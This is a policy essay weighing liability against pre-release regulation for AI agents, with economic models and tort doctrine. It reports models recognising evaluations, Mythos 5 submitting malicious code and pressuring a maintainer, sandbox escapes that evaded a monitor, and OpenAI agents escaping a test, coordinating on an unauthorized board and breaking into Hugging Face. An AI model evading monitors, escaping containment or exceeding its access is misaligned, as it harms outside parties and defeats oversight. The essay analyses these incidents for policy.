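Nobody yet knows how well the high-risk rules work. Reed and colleagues expect them to encourage box-ticking, because an inspector can check that a company ran a test without judging whether the test made anyone safer. They also argue that a fixed list of processes will suit some uses badly and miss dangers that nobody foresaw in 2024. For example, a developer can document known biases in its training data but probably cannot predict how the risks will differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London.

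The United States has no comparable statute, but its government has also acted before release. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly did not create a licensing requirement. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats the result as licensing in practice.

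This seems inconsistent with the same administration's argument that liability is the best guarantee of safety. It is also a poor model for people who want requirements before release. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Developers cannot design a model to meet a standard they have not seen, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials blocked a model because it was dangerous or because they found the company inconvenient.

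### What tests can show

Critics of prior requirements can reply that if nobody can predict what an agent will do, a test before release cannot predict it either.

Arithmetic supports the case for requiring safety before release, because an agent can pass thousands of tests and still cause large losses when it is widely used. Suppose an agent passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure. By the 3/n rule of thumb, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%, which approximates the solution to (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05. At that rate, the agent would fail about 10,000 times in 10 million tasks. If each failure cost $50,000, the total would be about $500 million.

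The agent's true failure rate could be close to zero, but 3,000 tests are too few to show it. A single failure among them would raise the limit to about 0.16%, or nearly 16,000 failures. Lowering the limit to 100 failures would take 300,000 clean tests, and the company would have to repeat them whenever it changed the model substantially.

More tests help only if the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has published evidence that makes this harder to assume. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that several properties that help people oversee AI agents are weakening, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the technical report accompanying AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered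 whether it was under evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news account of the study. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

A model can consider that possibility without behaving any differently, so the 96% does not measure how misleading the test was. Anthropic comes closer to measuring this by using tools that read a model's internal states to judge whether awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts met this standard, up from 32% for an earlier model, Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. When AISI tested two earlier Claude models, neither spontaneously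 tried to sabotage safety research, but AISI also acknowledged that it could not rule out that they acted differently because they recognized the test.

This problem does less damage to tests of capability. A model that breaks into a computer network during a test has shown that it can, whether or not it recognized the test, although a model that fails may have been holding back. The problem is more serious for tests of how a model tends to behave. Running more of these tests doesn't solve it, because if the model recognizes them as tests, even a million may reveal little about how it would act on a task it takes to be real.

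### Limits that need less prediction

Supporters of prior requirements can accept most of this and reply that testing is only one kind of requirement. The expected loss from an agent is the number of tasks times the failure rate times the cost of each failure. Testing is meant to measure the failure rate, while containment reduces the cost of a failure, whatever the rate is. If the company in the example kept backups that the agent could not reach, and this cut the cost of a failure from $50,000 to $500, then 10,000 failures would cost $5 million instead of $500 million.

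Limits on access work in a similar way. An agency that lets only vetted laboratories use a model with advanced biological skills does not have to predict each request, but it must still judge which laboratories to trust.

Under staged release, the small sample is a reason to start cautiously. Suppose a regulator lets the company run 30,000 real tasks after the agent completes 3,000 tests without a failure, and allows each larger stage only if the previous one also had no failures.

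| Stage | Tasks | Highest failure rate still plausible at the start | Failures at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trial | 30,000 | 0.1% | 30 |
| Wider trial | 300,000 | 0.01% | 30 |
| Large trial | 3,000,000 | 0.001% | 30 |
| General release | 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

If the agent does fail once in 1,000 tasks, the public suffers about 30 failures in the small trial, or fewer if the company stops at once, instead of 10,000 after a general release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* recommends a shift in this direction. It calls evaluation before deployment necessary but argues that control should center on staged deployment, live data from systems in use, incident handling and permission that developers must renew.

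Staged release works only if somebody notices the failures, and it will not reveal a shared flaw that causes no failures until some outside change triggers it. It is also unsuited to catastrophic risks, where even one failure is too many. It takes time, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 only about ten weeks after Mythos 5.1. Most importantly for the argument over liability, staged release depends partly on accountability after the fact. The people in the small trial bear some harm, and the company has to record it, report it and fix the cause before expanding the release.

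Containment can also fail. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) holds that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether" the models under test "behave as expected". AISI learned this during its own cybersecurity tests, when Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had been given internet access, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm followed. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring before resuming them (AISI, 2026).

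In a separate set of four incidents, a setup error connected Claude models to the open internet, although their instructions described a simulation without internet access. The models gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four, which had happened in January. These accidents came from fairly ordinary engineering mistakes, which people know how to reduce. But they happened during testing, so a requirement that takes effect only at release would come too late to prevent them. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market.

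More capable models may also escape containment that engineers have built correctly. AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes (isolated environments) while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, 凤凰网科技 reported. It refused to try in 64% of episodes, so it escaped unnoticed in roughly one episode in six. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. Containment requires much less prediction than testing does, but somebody still has to predict how well it will work.

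### Drugs and aircraft

Drug regulation shows how prior approval can hurt consumers by holding back new products. Before 1962, American law required companies to show only that a new drug was safe. That year, Congress began requiring proof that it was effective too. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman used data from before the change to estimate how many new drugs would have appeared without it. He concluded that the law had cut the number by more than half. He saw little evidence that it had kept many ineffective drugs off the market, and he put the net loss to consumers at the equivalent of a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

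Later economists accepted part of this. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), compared the United States with Britain, which had not passed the same law. In the 1960s, new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Something other than the American law therefore caused much of the decline, although the larger American fall suggests that regulation mattered.

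How quickly an agency approves products depends on its staff as well as its rules. In 1992, Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees and hire more staff, and approvals became faster. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons led to the loss of at most about 56,000. But *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems afterwards. Lives can be lost when a review is either too slow or too rushed. A 30-day review of an AI model would be much shorter than a drug trial, but it would still take up a large part of the ten weeks between two versions of Mythos.

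The Boeing 737 MAX shows that prior approval can also miss a danger. The aircraft had software that pushed its nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. The software always responded the same way to the same reading, so engineers could have predicted its failure much more easily than they could predict an AI agent's.

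The Federal Aviation Administration had certified the aircraft but delegated much of the work to Boeing employees. According to the US House transportation committee's final report in 2020, Boeing withheld crucial information about the software from the agency, its customers and pilots. An AI regulator that relied on developers' tests, or on evaluators whose reports developers could veto, would have the same weakness.

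The Boeing 737 MAX crashes also weaken the case for relying on liability. Boeing knew it would have to pay for crashes, but that did not make it careful enough. After the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the fault. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. The agency then grounded the aircraft for 20 months, which no court hearing the families' claims for damages would have ordered in time.

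## The case for combining the two

People who want both regulation and liability for AI often cite aviation, despite the 737 MAX, because flying is now very safe and they credit the combination. Marcus argued in September 2026 that the choice between liability and regulation is false. He agreed that AI companies should pay for the harm they cause, but objected that Sacks and another investor, Joe Lonsdale, treated this as a reason not to regulate. Marcus also called liability pointless without the right regulation. That is too strong, because tort law already covers carelessness that injures people or damages property, whether or not a regulator exists.

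In a post that Marcus quotes, Karen Kornbluh, a former director of the National AI Office, wrote that for cars, planes, drugs and financial services, the United States has government standards, verification, incident reporting and investigation, and liability for both violations and harms. "We should not sacrifice any of these in a rush," she added. Her examples show that combining the two is normal. They are much less helpful for choosing the right mixture, because these industries differ so widely. American carmakers, for example, certify their own compliance with federal standards, while drug companies must wait for the government to approve their products.

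### Four questions about a risk

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation better suits a risk: whether companies or the government know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much liability and regulation each cost to run.

A clothes shop's chatbot might sometimes promise refunds that the shop then refuses to pay. The shop knows its own policies and how often customers complain, and no agency could know as much about thousands of such shops. Shavell similarly argues that an official would know very little about the chance that a tree someone cuts down in their backyard will hit the neighbor's garage. The shop can also pay, because a thousand broken promises of $100 each come to only $100,000.

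Cost favors liability too. If a review before launch cost $10,000, reviewing 50,000 chatbots would cost $500 million, most of it spent on chatbots that would have done little harm. The costs of liability, which Shavell lists as legal services, the parties' time and the running of the courts, arise only after something has gone wrong. Only the chance of escaping a lawsuit weighs against liability, since hardly anyone will sue over $100. But a consumer agency could fine the shop, or one lawsuit could cover all its customers, without anyone approving the chatbot in advance.

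The answers are nearly the opposite for a frontier model that can break into computer networks. Its developer knows most about the model, but a government may know more about likely attackers and weak networks. The damage could exceed everything the developer owns, and victims might never learn which model an attacker had used. Review is also fairly cheap, because few companies build such models. Reviewing 20 models a year at $10 million each would cost $200 million, less than half the total for the chatbots.

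A coding agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's data is harder to classify. Customers notice the harm quickly and the vendor can usually afford to pay for it, but a single flaw could affect thousands of customers at once.

Shavell thinks existing law roughly follows this pattern, though he allows that interest groups influence it too. Governments leave most everyday accidents to the courts but regulate things like explosives and toxic chemicals. He notes that many, if not most, risky activities are subject to both liability and regulation.

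### A minimum rule topped up by liability

Shavell's companion model shows why a government might want both regulation and liability. Each company knows how much harm, h, it would do in an accident. The regulator knows only how h varies across companies, so it has to set one standard for all of them. Liability lets each company choose its own level of care, but it weakens the incentive to be careful because victims may not sue and a company can't pay more than its assets. A company with assets y that expects victims to sue with probability q acts as if the harm were q × min(h, y). A developer with $20 billion in assets that sees an even chance of a lawsuit over a $100 billion harm will take only as much care as a $10 billion harm would justify.

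If a regulator uses only a standard, the best one suits a company of average risk. It is too strict for safer companies and too lax for more dangerous ones. Adding liability gives the more dangerous companies a reason to exceed the standard, so the regulator can lower it and save the safer companies some money.

In Shavell's example, the harm an accident would cause, h, is equally likely to be any multiple of $1,000 from $10,000 to $100,000, and a company that spends x dollars on care has an accident with probability e^(−x/10). Ideally, the safest company would spend about $69 and the most dangerous about $92. The best standard, if used without liability, would require every company to spend $86.12.

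| Each company's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Best standard alongside liability | Companies that liability pushes above the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | Those that would do more than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | Those that would do more than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 | None |

The standard has to rise as liability gets weaker. In the first two rows, the best standard, s, satisfies −p′(s)h̄ = 1, where h̄ is the average harm among companies that would fall below the standard under liability alone. The regulator should therefore design the standard only for those companies. In the last row, liability is too weak to make any company exceed the standard, so adding liability does not change how much care companies take. It might still compensate some victims, but the model does not count that as a benefit.

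Using both can also achieve very little. In the first row, care and accidents together cost an average of $96.12 per company under the standard alone and about $94.73 under liability alone. Adding the $70 standard to liability saves another tenth of a cent. The model leaves out administrative costs, and almost any inspection system would cost more than this saving. Different numbers would produce larger gains, but a government cannot assume that a second instrument is worth having just because the first is imperfect.

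A minimum is more useful when the regulator knows something that companies don't. In another version of the example, part of the harm depends on a fact that only the regulator knows, and companies guess that it adds $10,000. If it adds nothing, the best minimum alongside liability is zero, because companies are already careful enough. If it adds $20,000, the best minimum is $81. An intelligence agency that had seen criminals preparing to misuse a certain kind of model might have this kind of information. Shavell assumes that such information is too complex or technical to pass on. But because there are only a few frontier developers, a confidential briefing might sometimes work as well as a rule.

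### When nobody knows what a court will require

Shavell's argument depends on the possibility that a company can't pay for the harm it causes or that its victims may not sue. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, give a reason for combining liability with regulation that applies even to a rich company that is certain to be sued. Under a negligence rule, the company may not know how much care a court will require. This uncertainty is a serious problem for AI agents, because courts have decided few cases about them.

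In a model first set out in a 1987 working paper, C(x) is the cost of taking care x, A(x) is the expected harm, and R(x) is the chance that a court would find that much care inadequate. Society wants C(x) + A(x) to be as low as possible, but the company minimizes C(x) + A(x)R(x). Extra care helps the company by making accidents less likely and by making it less likely to lose in court after one. The second effect can lead it to take too much care, but the chance that a court will excuse carelessness can lead it to take too little.

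Suppose a company is deciding how closely to monitor an AI agent. The percentages below are the chances that a court would find the company negligent after an accident.

| Monitoring | Cost of care | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Company's expected cost, fairly predictable court | Company's expected cost, unpredictable court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 (100%) | $240,000 (60%) |
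| Standard | $200,000 | $150,000 | $350,000 | $260,000 (40%) | $275,000 (50%) |
| Extra | $240,000 | $130,000 | $370,000 | $240,000 (0%) | $292,000 (40%) |

Standard monitoring is best for society. If the court is fairly predictable, the company buys extra monitoring because it can be sure of winning that way. The extra monitoring costs another $40,000 and prevents only $20,000 of harm. If the court is unpredictable, the company buys no monitoring and hopes to be lucky.

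A prior rule can correct the second mistake, even if it requires very little. Suppose a law sets a minimum that the company already meets without monitoring, and every court will require more than that. This removes the 40% chance that a court would excuse the company for having no monitoring. The chances of being held liable at the other levels rise in proportion, to 83% with standard monitoring and 67% with extra. The company now expects to pay $400,000 with no monitoring, $325,000 with standard monitoring and about $327,000 with extra, so it buys standard monitoring. Because the rule affects what companies expect from courts, Kolstad and colleagues conclude that it should generally require less than the ideal level of care.

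But the same rule makes matters worse if companies are already taking too much care, so a regulator has to know whether they are taking too much or too little. Kolstad and colleagues expect companies to take too little care when a technology is new. Their example is genetic engineering, which they contrast with car accidents, where courts have long experience. AI agents are closer to genetic engineering for now, so this argument for a minimum rule is fairly strong, but it will weaken as courts decide more cases.

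Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment with the same title, found a gap in the proof. The model multiplies the chance of losing in court by the average harm across all accidents, but the accidents for which courts find a company negligent may be worse than average. The proof works if courts award average expected harm instead of actual harm, and if the chance of an accident does not depend on the court's view. They call these assumptions mild, but the first is questionable for AI, because courts usually award the actual loss, and a jury that has just heard about an enormous loss may well demand more care.

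*The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* reaches a similar conclusion about combining the two through a different argument. It considers harms such as death, for which money can't fully compensate the victim, in situations where people can also limit their own exposure to the risk.

### Should following the rules protect a company?

Under both models, a company can meet the minimum requirements and still lose in court, as American law usually allows. Companies would often prefer a safe harbor, a promise that following the rules will protect them from lawsuits.

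In Shavell's example, if meeting the $70 standard protected companies from lawsuits, every company would spend only $70. The average cost of care and accidents would rise from about $95 to about $120. To offer that protection at a reasonable cost, the regulator would have to raise the standard to $86.12. So a legislature should not exempt companies from liability for meeting a minimum standard that was designed to work alongside it. The exemption would also cover failures that nobody had imagined when officials wrote the rule, and it would give companies a much stronger reason to lobby for weak rules.

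A safe harbor can be useful where liability makes companies too careful. If the law guaranteed that standard monitoring was enough to avoid liability, the company in the table would spend $200,000 on it and not waste money on more. But the regulator would have to know that standard monitoring was the right amount, and with AI agents it often won't know.

American courts have let federal approval block injury claims for some medical products but not others. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a balloon catheter barred an injured patient's state-law claims over its design. A year later, in Wyeth v. Levine, it upheld a verdict against a drug company even though the Food and Drug Administration had approved the drug's label. The Court noted that manufacturers know more about their drugs than the agency does, especially once the drugs are on sale. That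 reasoning applies well to AI, because the developer often learns about new failures first.

A legislature could also offer partial protection. It might protect a compliant company from punitive damages but not from compensating the victim, or protect it only against claims about a danger the regulator had examined. Either protection should lapse if the company withheld important information, as Boeing did.

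The opposite question is whether breaking a rule should prove that a company was at fault. Courts already count a violation as evidence of negligence, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that they may even treat it as conclusive if the law was meant to prevent the sort of harm that occurred. Relying on the rule saves a court from working out the ideal level of care and gives companies another reason to obey rules that inspectors find hard to check.

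When a company breaks a rule, it would be fairer to presume fault than to treat the violation as proof of fault. The company could then show that the breach made no difference or that its alternative was at least as safe. For example, a company might file a safety report a week late and then have an accident that the report could not have prevented. Another might replace an outdated safeguard with a better one that doesn't meet the exact wording of the rule.

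### The requested exemption and the Senate draft

An exemption from liability that required nothing in return would be worse than a safe harbor. According to Pringle, Bessent said AI labs had warned of a 10% chance of destroying the world while asking the government for "a liability shield", which he called "good business for them, bad business for the American people". Apart from OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill, the evidence that the labs asked for a general exemption is mostly Bessent's account.

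Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver and also called for government help in making safety standards binding. Marcus quotes a post in which Hawley accused AI chief executives of wanting an antitrust exemption "as a reward" and proposed making them liable instead. But Congress could do both, since an antitrust waiver would not stop a victim from suing.

In Shavell's model, a general exemption from liability would reduce the chance of a lawsuit to zero, so only regulation could make companies take more care than they would for their own sake. The United States has no binding federal safety standard for frontier models, so Bessent had good reason to refuse one. His refusal keeps liability in place but does not address the harms that liability deters poorly.

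Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that might have combined accountability after the fact with predictability, as Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. It would have given developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked models it judged unsafe, and developers could have challenged its decisions in federal court, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The commerce secretary might also have been able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

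"Duty of care" comes from negligence law, but here it would have applied before any harm occurred. The negotiators had published no text when Stan wrote, so outsiders could not tell whether victims could sue over a breach, or whether a decision not to block a model would protect its developer in court. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. American tort law is mostly state law, so a broadly worded clause could have removed much of the liability that the duty of care seemed to add.

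Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups in a September 16 letter asking the Senate for mandatory government standards, compulsory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. Their proposal is closer to Shavell's model, because a federal minimum would leave room for state courts to require more.

By September 29, bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The same day, AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026). In October, a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a separate framework for catastrophic risks (Law360,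 *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

### How much of each

People who favor using both instruments can still disagree about how strict each should be. One might want a license for every model and a low cap on damages, while another wants a one-page safety form and unlimited damages. "Use both" is therefore not yet a policy. It may even be worse than using one instrument, if companies pay for inspections that don't make them any more careful than liability already does.

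Shavell's model gives an exact answer only if we know how often victims sue, how much companies own and how much harm they might do, and nobody has reliable figures of this kind for AI agents. The answer is sensitive to these figures. Between the first and last rows of his example, companies' assets fall by a quarter and the chance of a lawsuit falls from 90% to 50%. As a result, liability goes from providing nearly all the benefit to adding none.

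Unlike the regulator in the theoretical model, a real regulator can easily tell a shop's chatbot from a frontier model and set a different minimum for each. For the chatbot, it might only require the shop to keep transcripts, which would also help customers prove their claims. A frontier model that can attack networks might need outside tests, a staged release and an agency with the power to block it. Liability would then mainly compensate victims and discourage carelessness that the rules miss.

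For coding agents, rules are best suited to safeguards that are cheap, easy to check and worthwhile for nearly every company, such as backups the agent can't delete. Shavell similarly observes that governments regulate where the necessary information is common knowledge or easy to obtain, as with pasteurizing milk. Liability is better suited to decisions that depend on a company's circumstances, like how many people should watch an agent at night.

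The right mixture will also change as courts decide more cases. Companies will have a better idea of what reasonable care means and will need less guidance from a minimum rule. But a company still won't be able to pay for a harm that exceeds its assets, so the minimum for the most dangerous models may have to stay high even after the law is settled.

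## Whether anyone can be held liable for harm nobody foresaw

Relying on liability makes sense only if courts will impose it for failures nobody predicted. Strict liability allows this, but negligence, the usual American rule, excuses people for harm that a reasonable person could not have foreseen. If courts treated every surprising act by an AI agent as unforeseeable, people harmed by the systems that are hardest to test in advance would also have the most trouble suing, and liability could hardly replace safety requirements.

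### How negligence uses foreseeability

To win a negligence case, a victim must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. Foreseeability can matter at each step. In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane traces its role in deciding whether a duty exists to cases like Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976), in which a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a woman and later killed her. The court held that a therapist could owe a duty to the person in danger, partly because the harm was so foreseeable.

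Judges often decide whether a defendant was careless by using a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A person is careless for omitting a precaution if B < PL, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. The result depends on foreseeability because the court uses the value of P that a reasonable person would have estimated beforehand.

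Courts also refuse damages for consequences too remote from the carelessness, a limit called proximate cause. Two British rulings show that the outcome can depend heavily on how a court describes the harm. In The Wagon Mound (1961), a ship's crew spilled oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil caught fire and damaged a wharf. The ship's operator did not have to pay, because it could have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf but not that it would burn on water. In Hughes v. Lord Advocate (1963), workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, and an explosion burned him. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but the boy won because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps near children.

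American courts similarly ask whether the harm came from one of the risks that made the conduct careless. A victim therefore only has to show that harm of the same general kind was foreseeable, even if the exact accident wasn't.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack, with looser restrictions than it applies to released products. According to Virtualization Review (2026), the models escaped the test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in an internal package proxy, software that fetches code from outside. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face said they had reached some internal datasets and several service credentials, but it found no evidence that they had altered its public models or software.

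OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on July 21. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), METR's investigation later found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of those agents carried out the attack. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Whether it was also unforeseeable depends on what OpenAI had to foresee.

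| What must be foreseeable | Example | Could OpenAI have foreseen it? |
|---|---|---|
| The exact act | These agents would use this flaw to enter Hugging Face | Almost certainly not, since the flaw was unknown |
| The kind of harm | Agents in a hacking test would break into an outsider's computers | Probably |
| The risk of letting such a system act | Hacking agents with fewer restrictions might do serious harm | Yes, which is why companies try to isolate these tests |

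OpenAI had reported a similar but much smaller incident in September 2024. When a hacking exercise failed to start properly, its o1 model found a misconfigured part of the test system and used it to get the answer. The model stayed inside OpenAI's own infrastructure, but the episode showed that a model in a hacking test might go around the intended task. A company that tests whether models can find unknown flaws also has good reason to expect that they will find some in the system meant to contain them.

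Liability should depend on whether someone could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, which is close to what courts already ask. If they had to foresee the exact act, the law would excuse nearly every harm a stochastic system could cause. A general awareness of risk is too weak a standard, because everybody knows that AI agents sometimes fail and almost no harm would be excused. OpenAI would probably lose the argument about whether it could have foreseen this kind of harm, but it might still win the case, because Hugging Face would also have to show that OpenAI could have prevented the attack at reasonable cost, perhaps by running the test on machines with no connection to the internet.

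Hugging Face might also have trouble showing a loss that courts will compensate, because American courts often refuse damages for purely financial losses caused by negligence, and much of the cost of a break-in comes from investigating it and replacing credentials. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts widen the duty of care to cover economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. This change would probably help Hugging Face more than a looser test of foreseeability.

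### Who has to do the foreseeing

Andrew Selbst, a law professor, argued in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) that negligence law will often fail to cover AI errors, because the people who use AI to make decisions can't foresee its specific mistakes. Suppose a doctor would misdiagnose ten patients in 100 and an AI tool would misdiagnose two others. They disagree about 12 patients, and the tool is right about ten of them. A reasonable doctor who can't tell which ten will follow the tool every time. Its errors then harm two patients, and neither can show that the doctor was careless.

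This argument is strong for users but weaker for developers, who don't have to spot each error as it happens. They can retrain a model, restrict what it does or decline to sell it for a certain purpose. A developer that knows its tool misses a particular disease can also warn doctors, and a doctor who ignores the warning may then be careless.

In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) bases blame on the choice of system rather than on the single output. He compares the developer to a company that makes a die. The company doesn't choose how any throw will land, but it chooses the number of sides and how the die is balanced. If harm occurs when a given number comes up five times in a row, the company can calculate before selling any dice that a fair six-sided die will cause harm in about 0.01% of five-throw sequences. Hilbert treats a language model as a die with an enormous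 number of sides. Its developer chose the training that shaped the odds, so the developer can be responsible for the rare outcomes without having intended any of them.

Hilbert then traces the human decisions behind a system, from choosing its objective to training, deployment, use and later supervision. Responsibility at each stage depends on what the people there knew or should have known, and on how specific their intentions were. On his account of the Hugging Face attack, the operator disabled safety controls and told the model only to score well on a security test. The agents then took at least 17,600 actions over four and a half days, all to raise their score. Hilbert argues that the people who set that goal can't disclaim responsibility for the means the model used to reach it.

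The analogy works well when a company knows the odds. Nobody can calculate the odds for an AI agent in the same way, and for most agents nobody has measured them. Hilbert says that the category of harm must be a foreseeable risk of the system, so his theory does not cover a kind of failure nobody has imagined. It also doesn't specify how broadly to define the category. He quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought it nonsense to say that you don't intend the means you use to achieve your end. But in July the agents selected the means, and OpenAI's staff may never have considered them. The staff's conduct seems closer to recklessness or negligence than to intention.

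Rane notes that people can usually guess how other people will behave, but that an AI system may fail in ways no person would. Her examples include an image classifier that recognized wolves by the snow behind them and a Claude model that stocked an office vending machine with tungsten cubes. Users cannot predict such failures by common sense, but developers can find at least some of them by testing. What is foreseeable therefore depends on how thoroughly the developer tests. Yet developers have little incentive to test, because a danger they never discover is easier to call unforeseeable.

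The legal rule changes that incentive. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a flaw that would do $5 million of harm. A $100,000 test would reveal the flaw, and repairing it would cost $1 million. Testing then costs $200,000 on average, including the possible repair, and prevents $500,000 of expected harm. If the company is liable only for flaws it knew about, it saves an average of $200,000 by not testing. If it is also liable for flaws it should have known about, it will test if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that a court would hold it liable for not testing.

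Rane would give developers of closed models a duty to investigate their systems' behavior and explain it to outsiders. In her view, regulators should require tests and disclosure, and courts should use the results to decide what each party could have foreseen. Courts in negligence cases already consider what a company should have known, so her proposal is fairly close to existing law. But a court can't easily reconstruct the results of a test that nobody ran. Rules specifying which tests a developer must perform would make it much easier to decide what was foreseeable, so a negligence system for AI may work best when it relies on some of the testing requirements it is supposed to replace.

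Rane's proposal would also leave users with some responsibility in practice. She cites a lawsuit over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot software, in which Tesla argued that the driver should have been paying attention. She says the jury found this unconvincing, but in August 2025 it assigned two-thirds of the fault to the driver and one-third to Tesla. Tesla's share, with punitive damages, still came to more than $240 million.

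### Strict liability for dangerous activities

Even the strict liability that American courts apply to blasting and other uncommon activities requires some foreseeability, though only of the general danger. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. A court wouldn't need to know why an AI agent behaved as it did or whether its developer could have stopped it.

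The Hugging Face attack might not qualify under the existing rule, because nobody suffered physical harm. Congress could write a broader rule. At a Senate hearing on September 30, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability partly because of misuse. If a criminal uses a general-purpose model to plan a fraud, strict liability might make the developer pay for a crime it had tried to prevent, even though most people use the model for harmless work. That could raise prices and insurance costs for everyone.

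This objection is much weaker for internal hacking tests with reduced safeguards. Few companies run such tests, outsiders have not agreed to the risk, and a rule that covered only escapes from them would not affect ordinary products. Such a rule would closely resemble the one for blasting. But these tests also reveal dangers, and a company could avoid the liability by not testing, then release a model without knowing what it could do. Strict liability for escapes therefore makes more sense if another law requires the tests.

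### Product liability and the chatbot suits

Product liability depends on a defect in the product, so it seems well suited to cases where nobody can say which engineer was careless. But American courts usually call a design defective only if a reasonable alternative would have reduced its foreseeable risks. The rule for manufacturing defects is stricter. If one bottle in a million leaves the factory cracked, the bottler is liable for any injury it causes, however good its inspections were. A bad output from a language model doesn't fit either category well. It is rare and random like the cracked bottle, but the company sold exactly the model it meant to sell.

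Families who blame chatbots for suicides have brought some of the first major cases. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk to AI characters, after the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead and treated the app as a product where her claims concerned its design. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words, but Hilbert notes that the judge was not yet willing to treat them as speech. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided what the companies should have foreseen.

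Foreseeability is an explicit issue in Raine v. OpenAI, which parents filed in California in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing his death and listed "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT among its defenses. According to Hilbert, many lawsuits linking chatbots to suicide or psychosis were still ongoing at the end of October 2026.

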